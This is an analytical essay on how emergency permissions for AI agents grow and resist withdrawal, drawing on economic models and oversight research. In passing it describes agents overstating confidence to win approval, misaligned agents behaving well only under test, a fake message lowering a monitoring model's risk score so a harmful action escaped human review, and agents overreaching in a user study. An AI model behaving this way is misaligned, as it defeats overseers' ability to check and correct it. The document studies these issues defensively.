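More importantly, an overseer doesn't have to let results determine how much it delegates. If a company required engineers to make three repairs in ten by hand, however well the agent performed, delegation would stay at 70 per cent and the trap would disappear. But the company would need to choose the share carefully, because with Δ at 2, skill would settle at only 0.18. Huang and Vishnoi also consider adding a penalty to each delegated task. In their equations, a penalty of 0.21 makes an AI with a skill of 0.8 as tempting as one with a skill of 0.5.

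### Losing the ability to check

The team may still be able to do repairs itself but become worse at judging the agent's repairs. The central claim of the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) is that "oversight degrades the overseer". The argument builds on Bainbridge (1983), who explained that people who supervise automation are poorly prepared to take over from it because they get out of practice and lose track of what the system is doing.

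Overseeing an agent is also difficult because the user has to pursue her own task while following plans, tool calls and results that the agent produces faster than she can read. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers coped by taking shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent would follow its plan or that code was correct because it passed its tests. Much of their other evidence comes from chatbots, older automation and self-reports. The evidence makes it plausible that people who oversee agents lose their skill at it, but doesn't establish how quickly.

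Losing the skill to make repairs increases the burden on a team that restores the rule, while losing the ability to spot bad repairs makes the team see less reason to restore it. Suppose the agent makes ten harmful changes a year, and the team catches eight in the first year and four in the second. Recorded failures have halved, which looks like a good argument for keeping the agent's access, but unnoticed harmful changes have tripled from two to six.

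Training could make this worse. Developers often train models on human feedback, and they judge deployed agents partly by how often users approve their actions. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training on those approvals will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make careful checking less likely. Mitchell and colleagues call this a potential feedback loop, and it could arise even if no developer wants inattentive users.

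One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a plan is already under way. That explains why adapting may be harder, but doesn't show that people will fail to do it. Checking an agent's work is also practice, and an engineer who reviews a hundred repairs may become good at spotting the mistakes this agent tends to make. A company can measure whether she gains more than she loses. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the overseer catches them, and having people regularly do the underlying work without AI.

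### When everyone else relies on agents too

So far the burden has come from inside the team. Customers and competitors can add to it. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, adapts the economist Brian Arthur's theory of technology adoption, in which a product can stay dominant over a better rival because so many people already use it. Hila's formula for what a user gains by delegating is

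P(n) ÷ C + rn,

where n is the number of users who delegate, P is the quality of the results, C is the effort they take, and r is the gain from doing as others do. Arthur's theory has the advantages of a technology grow as it spreads. Hila adds that the quality of the results eventually falls as more people delegate, because errors spread and fewer people can still recognise them.

A hypothetical industry of ten payment companies shows how this could lock in a permission. Companies that check their agents' work achieve a quality of 18 with an effort of 3, or 6 per unit of effort. Companies that let their agents work unchecked achieve a quality of 12 − 0.4n with an effort of 2, or 6 − 0.2n per unit of effort. Each company also gains 0.5 for every company that uses the same method, including itself, because these companies share tools, trained staff and customers' expectations about recovery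 times.

| | Each checking company gets | Each delegating company gets |
|---|---|---|
| All ten check | 11 | – |
| Seven delegate, three check | 7.5 | 8.1 |
| All ten delegate | – | 9 |

If all ten companies check their agents, each gets 11, and none has a reason to stop because the first to do so would get only 6.3. But suppose an industry-wide emergency leads seven to stop checking. None of the seven would gain by resuming checks alone, because it would get 8 instead of 8.1, and the other three would gain by stopping too. Once all ten have stopped, each gets only 9, but a company that resumed checks alone would get 6.5.

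Hila also describes the conflict as a prisoner's dilemma, in which delegating is the better choice for each user no matter what the others do, even though all of them would be better off if everyone checked. In the example above, the slide starts only after a shock, and the ten companies could return to checking by agreement, since none would gain by breaking it. In a prisoner's dilemma, the slide can start without a crisis, and any agreement needs audits or penalties because each company would gain by cheating. Hila's model is conceptual and concerns AI users in general, so it doesn't show which description fits companies that oversee agents.

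Hila also considers lock-in only one possible outcome. A lasting minority of users may keep verifying because they care about accuracy or understanding, and institutions may impose disclosure rules and audits. Widespread delegation could also break down if undetected errors accumulate. In the payment industry, one major loss of customer records might make checking a selling point.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, extend the same concern to whole economies and armed forces. They argue that organisations that refuse to rely on AI fall behind those that do. The pace of business then rises until only AI can keep up, people lose the skills they would need to take over again, and switching the systems off becomes as disruptive as shutting down a power grid. In this sequence, people lose control through "small, apparently sensible decisions, each justified by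 time saved or costs reduced". Hendrycks and colleagues assert this sequence without modelling it, and they leave out opposing pressure from insurers, regulators and customers who have suffered from an agent's mistakes.

### What stays in the agent's memory

The agent's own notes are a further obstacle. Many agents keep notes between tasks, and an agent that has spent months working under a looser rule will still have notes from that time after the rule is deleted.

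Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, tested something similar with an agent's self-description, the text that defines what sort of assistant it is. The original text called for careful answers that acknowledged uncertainty, and an edited version called for quick, decisive ones. Under the edited version, the agent stored memories of users who rewarded speed and confidence. Tallam then restored the original text but kept the memories. The agent was given five ambiguous tasks, such as deciding whether to deploy an urgent software fix, and a second model scored how strongly its answers showed the decisive style.

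| Condition | Decisive style |
|---|---|
| Original description, no memories | 2.0 |
| Edited description with memories | 7.0 |
| Original description restored, memories kept | 5.4 |

The edit and the memories together had raised the score by 5, and 3.4 of that increase, or 68%, remained after the original text was restored.

A follow-up pilot with two small models from different companies used ten tasks and measured how far each answer had moved from the original, without a model as judge. Again, most of the change remained after Tallam restored the description. He points out that the pilot can't show that the memories carried the old behaviour forward. The memories in this pilot were 50 generic technical questions and answers, and adding any text of that length to a model's input may change its answers about as much. He also didn't test restoring the description and clearing the memory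 together.

Neither experiment involved permissions. If the payment team revokes write access, the access controls will block the agent's changes regardless of what its notes contain. The notes could still lead the agent to propose the same forbidden repair each time, or to look for another way to carry it out, which would make the old rule more work to follow. This is an inference from a small experiment on style. If the agent's underlying model has not changed, the team could fix the problem fairly easily by deleting the notes from the period of the grant, though it would lose anything useful in them.

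### Steps that nobody can take back

Some consequences of granting a permission are permanent, and economists have studied such irreversible decisions. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop land that nobody could restore afterwards. If better information is coming, leaving the land alone has extra value, even for an owner who doesn't mind risk, because the owner can still develop it later but can't undo development. Henry (1974), in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, showed that planners who replace an uncertain future with its average will choose the irreversible option too often.

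The payment company can easily delete the agent's credential, but it can't undo disbanding the engineers who can recover the system by hand. Suppose the agent has a 0.7 probability of being reliable, and the company will know whether it is by the end of the next period. Keeping the engineers for that period costs 4. From then on, being without them saves 10 if the agent is reliable and costs 15 if it isn't.

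- Disbanding them now is worth 4 + 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 6.5.
- Waiting, and disbanding them only if the agent proves reliable, is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7.

A manager who compares disbanding the engineers only with keeping them permanently will find a gain of 6.5 and disband them. She would do better to wait, because waiting loses 4 but avoids an expected loss of 0.3 × 15 = 4.5.

By the same calculation, the argument for waiting fails if keeping the engineers for another period cost 5, and the company should disband them now. Waiting is also pointless if the company will learn nothing in the meantime or would ignore what it learned. Refusing an agent access can be irreversible too. If payments would stay down long enough to bankrupt the company, or a hospital needs the agent to keep running, granting access and withdrawing it later preserves more options.

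Trying the agent may also be the only way to find out whether it is reliable. That is a reason to grant it limited permissions while keeping the engineers on. A grant made during a crisis does the least damage when everyone treats it as this kind of trial. It does more damage when a finance department that had no part in the decision sees the agent working well and cuts the night rota.

### How reasonable steps can add up to a bad result

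Permissions usually grow in steps. The payment team's agent might start by reading logs, then correct one setting, then change any setting, and finally work at night without supervision. Each step may look sensible to the person approving it, even if nobody would have approved all of them on the first day.

If one overseer with unchanging standards counts every consequence of every step, the value of the whole is the sum of the values of the steps, so a series of gains can't add up to a loss. Anyone who claims that sensible steps can lead to a bad result therefore has to say which consequences the overseer left out or what changed along the way.

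Reviewers can easily overlook how permissions interact. Suppose that letting an agent read customer records and letting it send messages outside the company each have a benefit of 3 and an expected harm of 1. A reviewer who considers each permission separately approves both, expecting a total gain of 4. But an agent with both permissions can leak the records, which adds an expected harm of 10 and turns the gain into an expected loss of 6.

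A careful overseer may also let permissions accumulate because objecting takes effort. Suppose each small extension does 0.8 units more harm than good, and the meeting needed to contest it would do 1 unit of harm in lost time. It isn't worth contesting any single extension, but ten of them do 8 units of net harm. Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, discusses people's related tendency to let small changes pass because each seems too minor to fight over.

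Most of the mechanisms Volokh describes work by changing later decisions. One step can make the next one easier. A city that would never have paid for a full surveillance network may install street cameras for a limited purpose, then find that storing the recordings costs very little extra. A step can also change attitudes, because people take what the law already permits as a sign of what is acceptable. For the payment team, a secure connection to the production database, built for one emergency, removes most of the work of the next grant, and the agent's existing write access makes further access seem more normal. Volokh argues that supporters of a first step should weigh its benefits against the risk that it makes a later step they oppose more likely.

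A step can also change who decides. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2012), in *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs*, model groups whose current choices determine who will hold power over the next choice. Suppose a company's security office approves all of its agents' permissions, and considers letting product teams approve routine ones themselves. These are the values that each side places on the possible arrangements:

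| Arrangement | Security office | Product teams |
|---|---|---|
| Office approves everything | 0 | 0 |
| Teams approve routine permissions | 3 | 1 |
| Agents work unsupervised | −4 | 5 |

The office prefers the middle arrangement to the present one. But if the middle arrangement also lets the teams decide what counts as routine, they will move on to the last one, leaving the office with −4 instead of its present 0. A short-sighted office takes the middle step and regrets it, while a far-sighted one refuses, so both sides miss an arrangement they prefer to the present one. Acemoglu and his co-authors find that groups often resist beneficial changes for this reason. A slippery slope can therefore do harm even if nobody goes down it, because it can make overseers refuse autonomy that would have been safe. If the office kept the power to define "routine", it could take the middle step without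 that fear.

### Comparing the whole with the original rule

An overseer can block several of these mechanisms by reviewing all of an agent's permissions together and comparing them with the original rule instead of last month's settings. A single meeting that takes 1 unit of effort then deals with ten extensions that have done 8 units of harm. A reviewer who looks at the whole list is also more likely to notice that the agent can both read customer records and send messages. If each extension was worthwhile because the agent had proved reliable or the work had changed, the permissions will pass the review, and their growth isn't permission creep.

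But the comparison doesn't make it easier to go back. With the numbers at the start of this section, a company that reviews the access in the fourth period finds a burden of 13 and restores the rule. If it waits until the tenth, it finds a burden of 25 and correctly leaves the access in place. The late review could still show that the company should never have let the burden grow this large, and that it should start retraining its engineers before it tries to withdraw any access.

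The comparison also doesn't help if the reviewers have changed. Engineers who joined after the grant have never worked without the agent, and a product team that gained power from an earlier step will probably approve that step again. Unless someone wrote down why the original rule existed and what the team could do by hand at the time, the reviewers will know which permissions the agent used to have, but not whether the company could manage with only those again.

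## Rules, exceptions and expiry dates as ways to bind the overseer

Overseers can review an agent's permissions after they have grown, but they can also act beforehand with a commitment device, an arrangement that prevents them from breaking their own rule or penalizes them for doing so. The payment team could, for example, lock away the only credential that can change the production database, so that nobody can reach it at night. The engineer on call then couldn't give in to the temptation to let the agent in, but she also couldn't let it in during a crisis so severe that the whole team, if asked in the quiet week, would have told her to.

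*Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) studies this choice for a saver who expects both to face temptation and to learn something new about her needs. She wants few enough options to resist temptation, but enough to act on what she learns. If others could check this information, she could write down in advance how much to save in each case. But only she can see it, so she could always claim that this month is special. Amador and colleagues find that the best arrangement always includes a minimum level of saving.

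For the payment team, the equivalent of a minimum saving rule would be a limit on the size of a grant. The engineer knows best how bad the outage is, so she decides whether the agent gets access, but the rule limits that access to the affected servers and to one night. Halac and Yared, who use the same approach to study governments with a present bias, point out that a fiscal constitution can't spell out what to do about every shock. A rule about outages can't either, so the engineer should keep some choice.

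### Rules with an escape clause

An escape clause lets an overseer suspend a rule in stated emergencies, usually with a penalty for doing so. Flood and Isard (1989), in *Monetary Policy Strategies*, argue for a similar approach in central banking that combines a simple rule outsiders can verify with some discretion. They find it attractive when time inconsistency is a serious problem and when waiting to learn the right response to a rare shock would be harmful. The payment team is plausibly in that position. With five or six serious outages a year, it can't wait until it has seen enough of them to write a complete list of exceptions.

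A government can appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, while keeping the power to dismiss her if it accepts the political damage. In ordinary times, the prospect of that damage protects her. In an extreme shock, the government would accept it, and because she knows this, she gives way and lets policy respond. This arrangement allows for extreme shocks without anyone having to define them in advance.

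If lifting the payment team's rule always meant waking the head of security, engineers would do it only when the outage seemed worth the trouble. Stating the conditions for lifting the rule can also help if somebody can check them afterwards. A condition such as "payments have been down for twenty minutes" is easier to check the next day than "a serious emergency", which people could argue about.

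### A ban, free choice and an expiry date

The table uses the present-bias model to compare three of these arrangements, valued as the team would value them in a quiet week. The model's naive overseer expects to restore the rule promptly, at a burden of 10, but never does, so the access causes later harm of 19.

| Benefit of access in the crisis | Ban | Free choice | Access that ends next period |
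|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | −11 | −1.5 |
| 15 | 0 | −4 | 5.5 |
| 40 | 0 | 21 | 30.5 |

With a benefit of 15, free choice is worth 15 − 19 = −4, so the team would be better off with a ban. The overseer wrongly expected to end the access itself in the next period. If an expiry date does end it then, the team gains 15 and later bears the burden of going back, for a net value of 15 − 0.95 × 10 = 5.5.

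An expiry date doesn't remove the bias from the original decision. With or without one, the naive overseer treats a later cost of 9.5 as 6.65, so it still approves access worth only 8. But the expiry date reduces the most that such a mistake can lose from 12.35 to 2.85.

These figures assume that the crisis is over when the access ends. If payments are still down, a fixed expiry could cut the agent off mid-repair, so the engineer needs some way to renew. But renewal also lets the naive overseer put off restoring the rule again. If renewing takes one click, the overseer does it every time, because restoring the rule next period feels like only 7.65, compared with 10 now.

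With a benefit of 15, n renewals after the crisis reduce the value of the grant to −4 + 9.5 × 0.95^n. Seventeen renewals eliminate its advantage over a ban, and an overseer that renews forever ends up with the same −4 as under free choice. The overseer thinks renewing saves it 10 − 7.65 = 2.35, so a renewal procedure that takes more trouble than that will make it let the access lapse.

An expiry date is therefore a better remedy for forgetting than for procrastination. It ends forgotten permissions automatically, but somebody who wants to keep a permission for another week will renew it unless renewal is difficult or someone else decides.

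### What an override should cost

With a present-bias factor of 0.7, the overseer ignores 30 per cent of every later cost. A charge equal to the ignored part, felt at the moment of the grant, brings the overseer's decision back into line with the one it would make in the quiet week. If the grant is permanent and the overseer knows it, the later cost is 19 and the charge is 0.3 × 19 = 5.7. Added to the 13.3 the overseer already counts, the charge means it grants access only when the benefit exceeds 19, as the team would have wanted.

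| Grant | True later cost | Cost as the overseer feels it | Correct charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent, and the overseer knows it | 19 | 13.3 | 5.7 |
| Permanent, but the overseer expects to withdraw it next period | 19 | 6.65 | 12.35 |
| Really ends next period | 9.5 | 6.65 | 2.85 |

A naive overseer needs a much larger charge for a permanent grant, because the charge has to correct the overseer's false expectation as well as its bias. An expiry date removes the false expectation, which lowers the right charge to 2.85. The right charge for each renewal is also 2.85, because renewing postpones the same burden by one period.

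The penalty has to be immediate, because the overseer would discount a later one too. A penalty that came one period later would have to be about 8.6 to have the same effect as an immediate 5.7. For the same reason, having to wake a senior colleague would probably influence an engineer at two in the morning, while a deduction from the department's annual budget may not.

Whoever imposes the charge must be unable or unwilling to waive it during the crisis, which rules out the engineer. A finance department could bill product teams for each hour of emergency access, or an insurer could raise the premium of a company that uses it often. A contract could require the company to tell its customers each time it uses emergency access. The form of the charge matters because the company loses the hours its staff spend on paperwork but keeps money that moves between its departments. A permanent grant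 with a benefit of 25 is worth 6 after its later harm is subtracted, and losing 5.7 to paperwork would use up nearly all of that.

If the charge is too high, it blocks good grants. A charge of 15 on a permanent grant would raise the engineer's threshold to 28.3. She would then refuse access with a benefit between 19 and 28.3, and the company could lose up to 9.3 each time. A high charge can also weaken the rule. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, identify the cost of breaking a strong commitment as a key reason why policymakers avoid making one. A payment team that feared the charge could write a looser standing rule so that it seldom needed an override. Or an engineer could borrow a colleague's credential, and the company would then lose its record of the grant as well.

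A charge that is too low may achieve nothing. In the fallback model, the security office reduces the loss by 8 when it gives in to an unprepared team. With a charge of 5, the office therefore still gives in, teams still don't prepare, and the office incurs the charge in every crisis. Only a charge above 8 would make teams prepare.

Even a large charge can fail to stop the office from granting access if enough teams expect it to fail. Suppose one outage hits all twelve teams, the office must make a single decision for all of them, and granting access carries a charge of 50. If every team has a fallback, refusing leads to a loss of 12 × 3 = 36 and granting to 12 × 12 = 144 even before the charge, so the office refuses. If no team has one, refusing leads to a loss of 240 and granting to 144 + 50 = 194, so the office grants access. It does so whenever ten or more teams are unprepared. A team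 that expects the others to prepare should therefore prepare too, but one that expects ten others not to prepare would waste its effort by doing so. Economists had a similar worry about the European Monetary System, in which governments could change their pegged exchange rates but would suffer politically for it. Here, the company would need a charge above 96 to ensure that the office refuses even when no team has a fallback.

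### Promises about authority

In most organisations, whoever sets such a charge can also abolish it. *Informal Authority in Organizations* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1999) starts from the claim that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision. The boss therefore keeps formal authority, and delegation is a promise that lasts only as long as she prefers to keep it.

Suppose an overseer has promised to accept a subordinate's projects, and one comes up that would lose her 10 units. If she blocks it, she avoids the loss, but the subordinate stops believing her and she has to make the decisions herself from then on. In the model of Baker and colleagues, she keeps the promise if her gain from delegation in each later period is greater than the immediate loss multiplied by her discount rate. At a rate of 5 per cent, delegation has to be worth more than 0.5 units a period to her. The promise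 is less reliable when she is more impatient or has more to lose by accepting the project.

An overseer has the same difficulty with a promise to refuse. When the security office gives in to an unprepared team, it reduces its loss that night by 8. If no team ever believes it again, the expected loss rises from 2.9 to 3.6 in every later period, and with a discount factor of 0.95 that increase adds up to 0.7 × 19 = 13.3. Because 13.3 is more than 8, a patient office would refuse even without a charge, to protect its reputation.

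This depends on how often crises occur. If the probability of a crisis is 25 per cent instead of 30, the advantage of having fallbacks is only 0.25 a period, which adds up to 4.75, and the office gives in. Fallbacks are worth building when the probability is above about 22 per cent, but the office's promise is self-enforcing only above about 27 per cent. Between those figures, the company would benefit from the rule but can't rely on reputation to maintain it. Reputation also depends on people remembering, so a reorganisation or a new head of security could destroy it.

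Promises to leave authority in place are easily broken too. An office might tell a product team that its agent can keep a permission as long as its error rate stays low, then withdraw it after an alarming incident at another company. *Hands Off! How Organizational Design Can Make Delegation Credible*, a paper on delegation within firms, treats such reversals as harmful because the benefits of delegation depend on motivated employees. It calls delegation credible when it is rational for managers not to overrule or renege. A team that expects the office to renege has less reason to make its agent reliable.

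The two promises depend on each other. An engineer who doubts that she would get emergency access next time has good reason to keep it this time. So an overseer that wants permissions returned promptly has to grant them reliably in real emergencies.

Some firms sell a division because they could not otherwise stop themselves from interfering in it. A company could similarly let an outside body decide on emergency access. The company's promises about access would then be believable, but it would depend on that body's judgement and on being able to reach it at any hour.

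### When more autonomy is safe

Economic models of delegation usually assume a human subordinate, but *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models an AI agent and a human who make simultaneous choices at every step. The agent either acts or asks, and the human either trusts or oversees. The human can replace the agent's action or shut it down only if the agent asks and she has chosen to oversee. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to represent settings where forced intervention is too costly or impossible.

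They prove that if an agent benefits from acting when it could have asked, its choice to act does not make the human worse off, provided two conditions hold. First, the agent and the human must be playing a potential game, meaning that a single shared function reflects any gain or loss that either player causes itself by changing its own behaviour. Second, the part of the human's payoff outside this function must not fall when the agent asks less, which is called the ask-burden assumption.

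The proof is that if the agent gains by acting, the shared function must have risen, because the rest of the agent's payoff depends only on the human's behaviour. The human's payoff contains the same function, and the ask-burden assumption ensures that the rest of her payoff doesn't fall, so she gains too. A designer can satisfy both conditions by giving the two players an identical reward, with a large penalty for unsafe actions and a small one for each question and each check.

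The guarantee weakens quickly when the human's and the agent's interests differ. If each one's reward can differ from a shared reward by up to κ per step, a move towards autonomy that benefits the agent can lower the human's total value by as much as 4κ ÷ (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.95, that is 80κ. A product team could create such a difference in rewards by training its agent mainly on recovery times.

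The ask-burden assumption also leaves out the benefit an engineer can get from answering the agent's questions, which gives her some practice. If the reward counts every question only as a burden, an agent that stopped asking could look harmless while her ability to take over declined. The model also assumes that the human has one fixed set of preferences, so it doesn't help when the engineer's judgement during an outage differs from the team's judgement in the quiet week.

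Overman and Bayati tested the idea in a simple grid world, where an agent had learned efficient routes before the experimenters placed lava across them. The simulated human could see danger but could only choose a safe move at random. Over training, the share of runs with a violation fell from about 15 per cent to zero, and the share of steps on which each player intervened fell from about half to 28.2 per cent.

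The second test used 144 scenarios, 30 of them held back for testing, in which an assistant operates tools such as email and payment services. Two language models, each with about 30 billion parameters, played the agent and the human. After training, the agent asked at 99.4 per cent of risky steps and 3.9 per cent of safe ones, and the simulated human oversaw 99.8 per cent of risky steps and 2.7 per cent of safe ones. The result shows that two models can learn to coordinate under a shared reward, but it provides no evidence about tired engineers because no people took part.

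### Committing to a threshold

*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* models an overseer that approves an action only if the agent reports enough confidence in it. The paper proves that if some tasks exceed what the agent can do reliably, the agent can't always do all three of the following: choose the most useful action, report its confidence accurately and get approval.

Suppose the overseer requires a confidence of 0.9 and the agent's true chance of success is 0.7. The paper's main scoring rule penalises the squared error, so the penalty for overstating by 0.2 is 0.04 times the weight on accuracy. If approval is worth more than this penalty to the agent, training will favour the overstatement.

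An overseer that knows these incentives can correct for them. If approval is worth 0.04 on the same scale, and the overseer wants only actions with at least a 0.7 chance of success, it should require a reported chance of 0.9. Actions with a true chance of 0.7 or more will then pass. Below that, the penalty for overstating the chance enough to pass exceeds the value of approval. But an engineer who lowers the requirement to 0.8 during an outage, believing this still leaves a margin above 0.7, will approve actions with a true chance as low as 0.6. If approval is worth more than 0.09 to the agent, even requiring a reported chance of 1 will let through some actions below 0.7.

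In the paper's commitment solution, the overseer fixes in advance both the threshold and the list of actions the agent may take alone. The agent hands all other tasks to a competent delegate, such as a human expert, to carry out. The agent remains as helpful as possible and reports its confidence accurately, but gives up autonomy on those tasks.

The solution assumes an enforcement mechanism that blocks any departure from the plan, and the paper says this doesn't follow from the agent's incentives. It also assumes that the delegate performs the difficult tasks as well as an ideal agent would. The payment team's engineers may no longer meet that standard after the AI agent has handled every outage for half a year.

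A second solution separates the roles. One model chooses the actions and another, the critic, reports how likely they are to succeed. The critic gets no reward for autonomy, so it has no incentive to exaggerate and its honesty doesn't need to be enforced. However, this version drops actions that fail the threshold instead of passing them to someone else, so payments could stay down during an outage. The critic also has to be accurate, because the share of unreliable actions that get through grows in proportion to its errors. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* leaves building and training both solutions to future work.

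### Committing to act on a test

An overseer could also test an agent before giving it authority. In *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) consider an agent that may be misaligned, meaning that it prefers an action the overseer doesn't want. If such an agent can tell a test from the real task, it will behave well in the test and badly afterwards, so the test is worthless. In their model, the overseer therefore erases the agent's memory between runs and makes the tests look identical to the real task. The agent then has to choose each action with the same probability in both.

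Suppose that good behaviour in deployment is worth 2 to the overseer and bad behaviour is worth −1. A misaligned agent gains 3 from behaving badly in deployment and loses 1 from behaving well, so it prefers deployment to being left out if it has to behave well at most three quarters of the time. An agent that behaves well three quarters of the time is worth 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 = 1.25 to the overseer. If one agent in five is misaligned, perfect screening would be worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, while deploying both kinds, with the misaligned ones behaving well three quarters of the time, would be worth 1.6 + 0.2 × 1.25 = 1.85.

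To get the 1.85, the overseer must threaten not to deploy agents that do badly in tests. But a bad result shows only that the agent is misaligned, and deploying a misaligned agent that usually behaves well would still gain 1.25. After the test, the overseer would rather deploy it, so the threat isn't believable. The security office has the same problem when it threatens to refuse an unprepared team. Chen and colleagues prove that an overseer without commitment can't do better than perfect screening, which gives 1.6 in this example.

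Commitment matters even more if the overseer can't erase the agent's memory. The overseer can choose the number of tests at random so that the agent can't be sure whether it is being tested. If the overseer can commit to this, enough tests will again bring it close to the best possible result. But it must sometimes deploy an agent blindly, knowing that a misaligned one would then certainly behave badly. If it can't commit, testing gives it no better result than relying on its initial guess.

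These results are mathematical and depend on keeping the agent uncertain about which task is real, although an overseer who can commit to a policy can still screen well when some information leaks. They suggest a practical precaution for trials of new permissions. The overseer can write down beforehand what result would end the trial, and give someone other than the agent's users the job of ending it.

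### Authority that depends on current evidence

An overseer can also write the response to bad evidence into software. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a system that sets an agent's permissions based on current evidence that it is safe, within a ceiling set by the overseer. Each change in the agent's authority gets a new version number. In the paper's example, a trading agent receives approval for an order under version 41. While the order is queued, the system responds to new evidence by cutting the agent's trading limit and moving to version 42. A checkpoint then rejects the old order, and the agent has to get fresh approval.

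The agent's authority can recover in the same way when the evidence does. This takes many decisions away from people under pressure. But unusual conditions are the most likely to invalidate earlier evidence, so in a crisis the system may cut the agent's authority just when its overseer most wants help. That may be the right response, but the overseer will be tempted to raise the ceiling or change the policy, and the version numbers don't prevent that. Shajari tested whether the system cuts and restores authority and rejects old approvals, using constructed scenarios and a simulated broker. The tests didn't examine how overseers respond to these rules.

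*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) ties each approval to the exact rule, input and proposed output that the reviewer saw. If any of them changes before the agent acts, the approval lapses. If no qualified reviewer responds by the deadline, the agent must wait or stop. For the payment team, these rules would prevent an approval for forty servers from becoming an approval for all of them. Like any ban, they could also stop the agent from acting when action is needed, for example if nobody answers during a severe outage.

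Zabolotnii's design also requires every mandatory check to pass, so a good result on one can't compensate for a failure on another. In 174 constructed coding cases, a rule that added up risk scores using the example weights allowed 56 of the 63 actions it should have blocked. With weights and a threshold chosen in hindsight, however, the scoring rule matched the all-checks rule. A model from another company then wrote 124 more cases without seeing the design, and the all-checks rule let through 35 of the 79 faults they contained, because no check tested for those faults. He tested the expiry of approvals separately, on 18 hand-written sequences and 24 synthetic episodes. No working organisation took part in any of these tests.

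### Second approvers and rehearsed fallbacks

A company can require a second person to approve emergency access. Shajari mentions independent approval as a control that software can borrow from firms, which divide sensitive duties between employees. Whether it would correct a present bias depends on who the second person is. A colleague who hears the same alarms may also approve any permanent grant with a benefit above 13.3. One who feels no immediate relief when payments resume would apply a threshold closer to the correct one, 19. But a security officer who is blamed for corrupted records and gets no credit for a quick recovery may refuse even a grant worth 40. None of these predictions comes from a test.

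An AI model could act as the second approver, though it has its own weaknesses. Zabolotnii cites a research deployment in which a model scored each action for risk out of 10, and any score of 3 or more stopped the action until a human decided. A fake message from the user reduced the average score of one harmful action from 8.1 to 3.7, and in 12 of 30 runs the score fell below 3, so the action avoided human review.

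Weber and Taneja (2026), in *Making Agents More Consistent*, apply different rules to loosening and tightening an agent's permissions. Their system turns the agent's repeated tasks into fixed scripts that run without further reasoning. A person has to authorise each move to a script, but nobody has to authorise withdrawing one, and an automatic warning can trigger the withdrawal. This removes the meeting or form that might delay a return to the old rule. It does not address lost skills or conflict with customers. People may also hesitate to give up a permission over a minor warning if regaining it is slow.

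The same system checks that a change can be reversed before allowing it. A script can't enter service until a test confirms that the older method still runs, and the older method continues to handle the cases the script doesn't cover. Both methods belong to the AI system, so the check doesn't keep engineers in practice. The equivalent for the payment team would be to repair some faults by hand every month and to give the agent no new permissions after a failed drill.

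Drills could make other controls less necessary. Suppose they reduce the burden of restoring the rule from 10 to 2.5. Even the naive overseer restores the rule at once when the burden is below about 3. With a benefit of 15, the grant is then worth about 12.6, compared with 5.5 under an expiry date and −4 under free choice. Drills are better than an expiry date if they cost less than about 7.1 per crisis, but they may cost more than that at a company with few crises.

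Weber and Taneja measured the consistency, cost and accuracy of their scripts, mainly on database questions. Those results include no tests of the withdrawal rule or the check on the older method. Their plan for supervising the reviewers is also a proposal. The system would record how long each reviewer takes, how often she opens the evidence and how often she refuses. If reviewers approved within seconds, left the evidence unopened and refused nothing for a quarter, the system would stop admitting new scripts without supervision. An overseer could watch for the same signs when permissions come up for renewal, although a quarter without refusals could also mean every request was reasonable.

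## Experiments on how people approve agents' actions

A commitment device only works if the overseer chooses to use it. Many permission systems offer a simple one, a standing "never" rule. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ting Yan tested whether people choose that rule and how well their rules restrain an agent.

The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, errands and travel. Eleven of its 18 actions were part of the user's request, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond the request, which Yan calls overreach. For example, the assistant tried to buy a $25 lounge pass, permanently delete an old timesheet and read the user's private messages.

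One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, an AI model let eight actions through and referred ten, including all seven overreach actions, to the participant. The third group first wrote a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approve each action | AI model screens actions | User writes rules |
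|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the user saw a prompt | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the people who approved each action, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 8.1 to 32.1 points. The adjusted gap with the second group was 14.5 points, but it wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan later added some participants to the rule-writing group without random assignment. Among participants who joined before that, the gap between the rule-writing group and the people who approved each action was 25 points.

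### Rules that leave the decision open

The 35 participants in this group set 140 rules, choosing "ask" for 114, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. They faced 245 overreach actions in total. Their "never" rules blocked 31 of these and their "allow" rules let 15 through. Participants got prompts for the other 199 and approved 133. So 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead did so because a person approved them when prompted.

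The approval rate at these prompts is high partly because anyone who had written "never" for a category didn't get a prompt for it. But that can't explain why this group blocked less overreach overall, because the overall figure includes everything the "never" rules stopped. Perhaps people who have just written rules feel protected and treat the prompts as a formality, but the experiment can't show whether they do.

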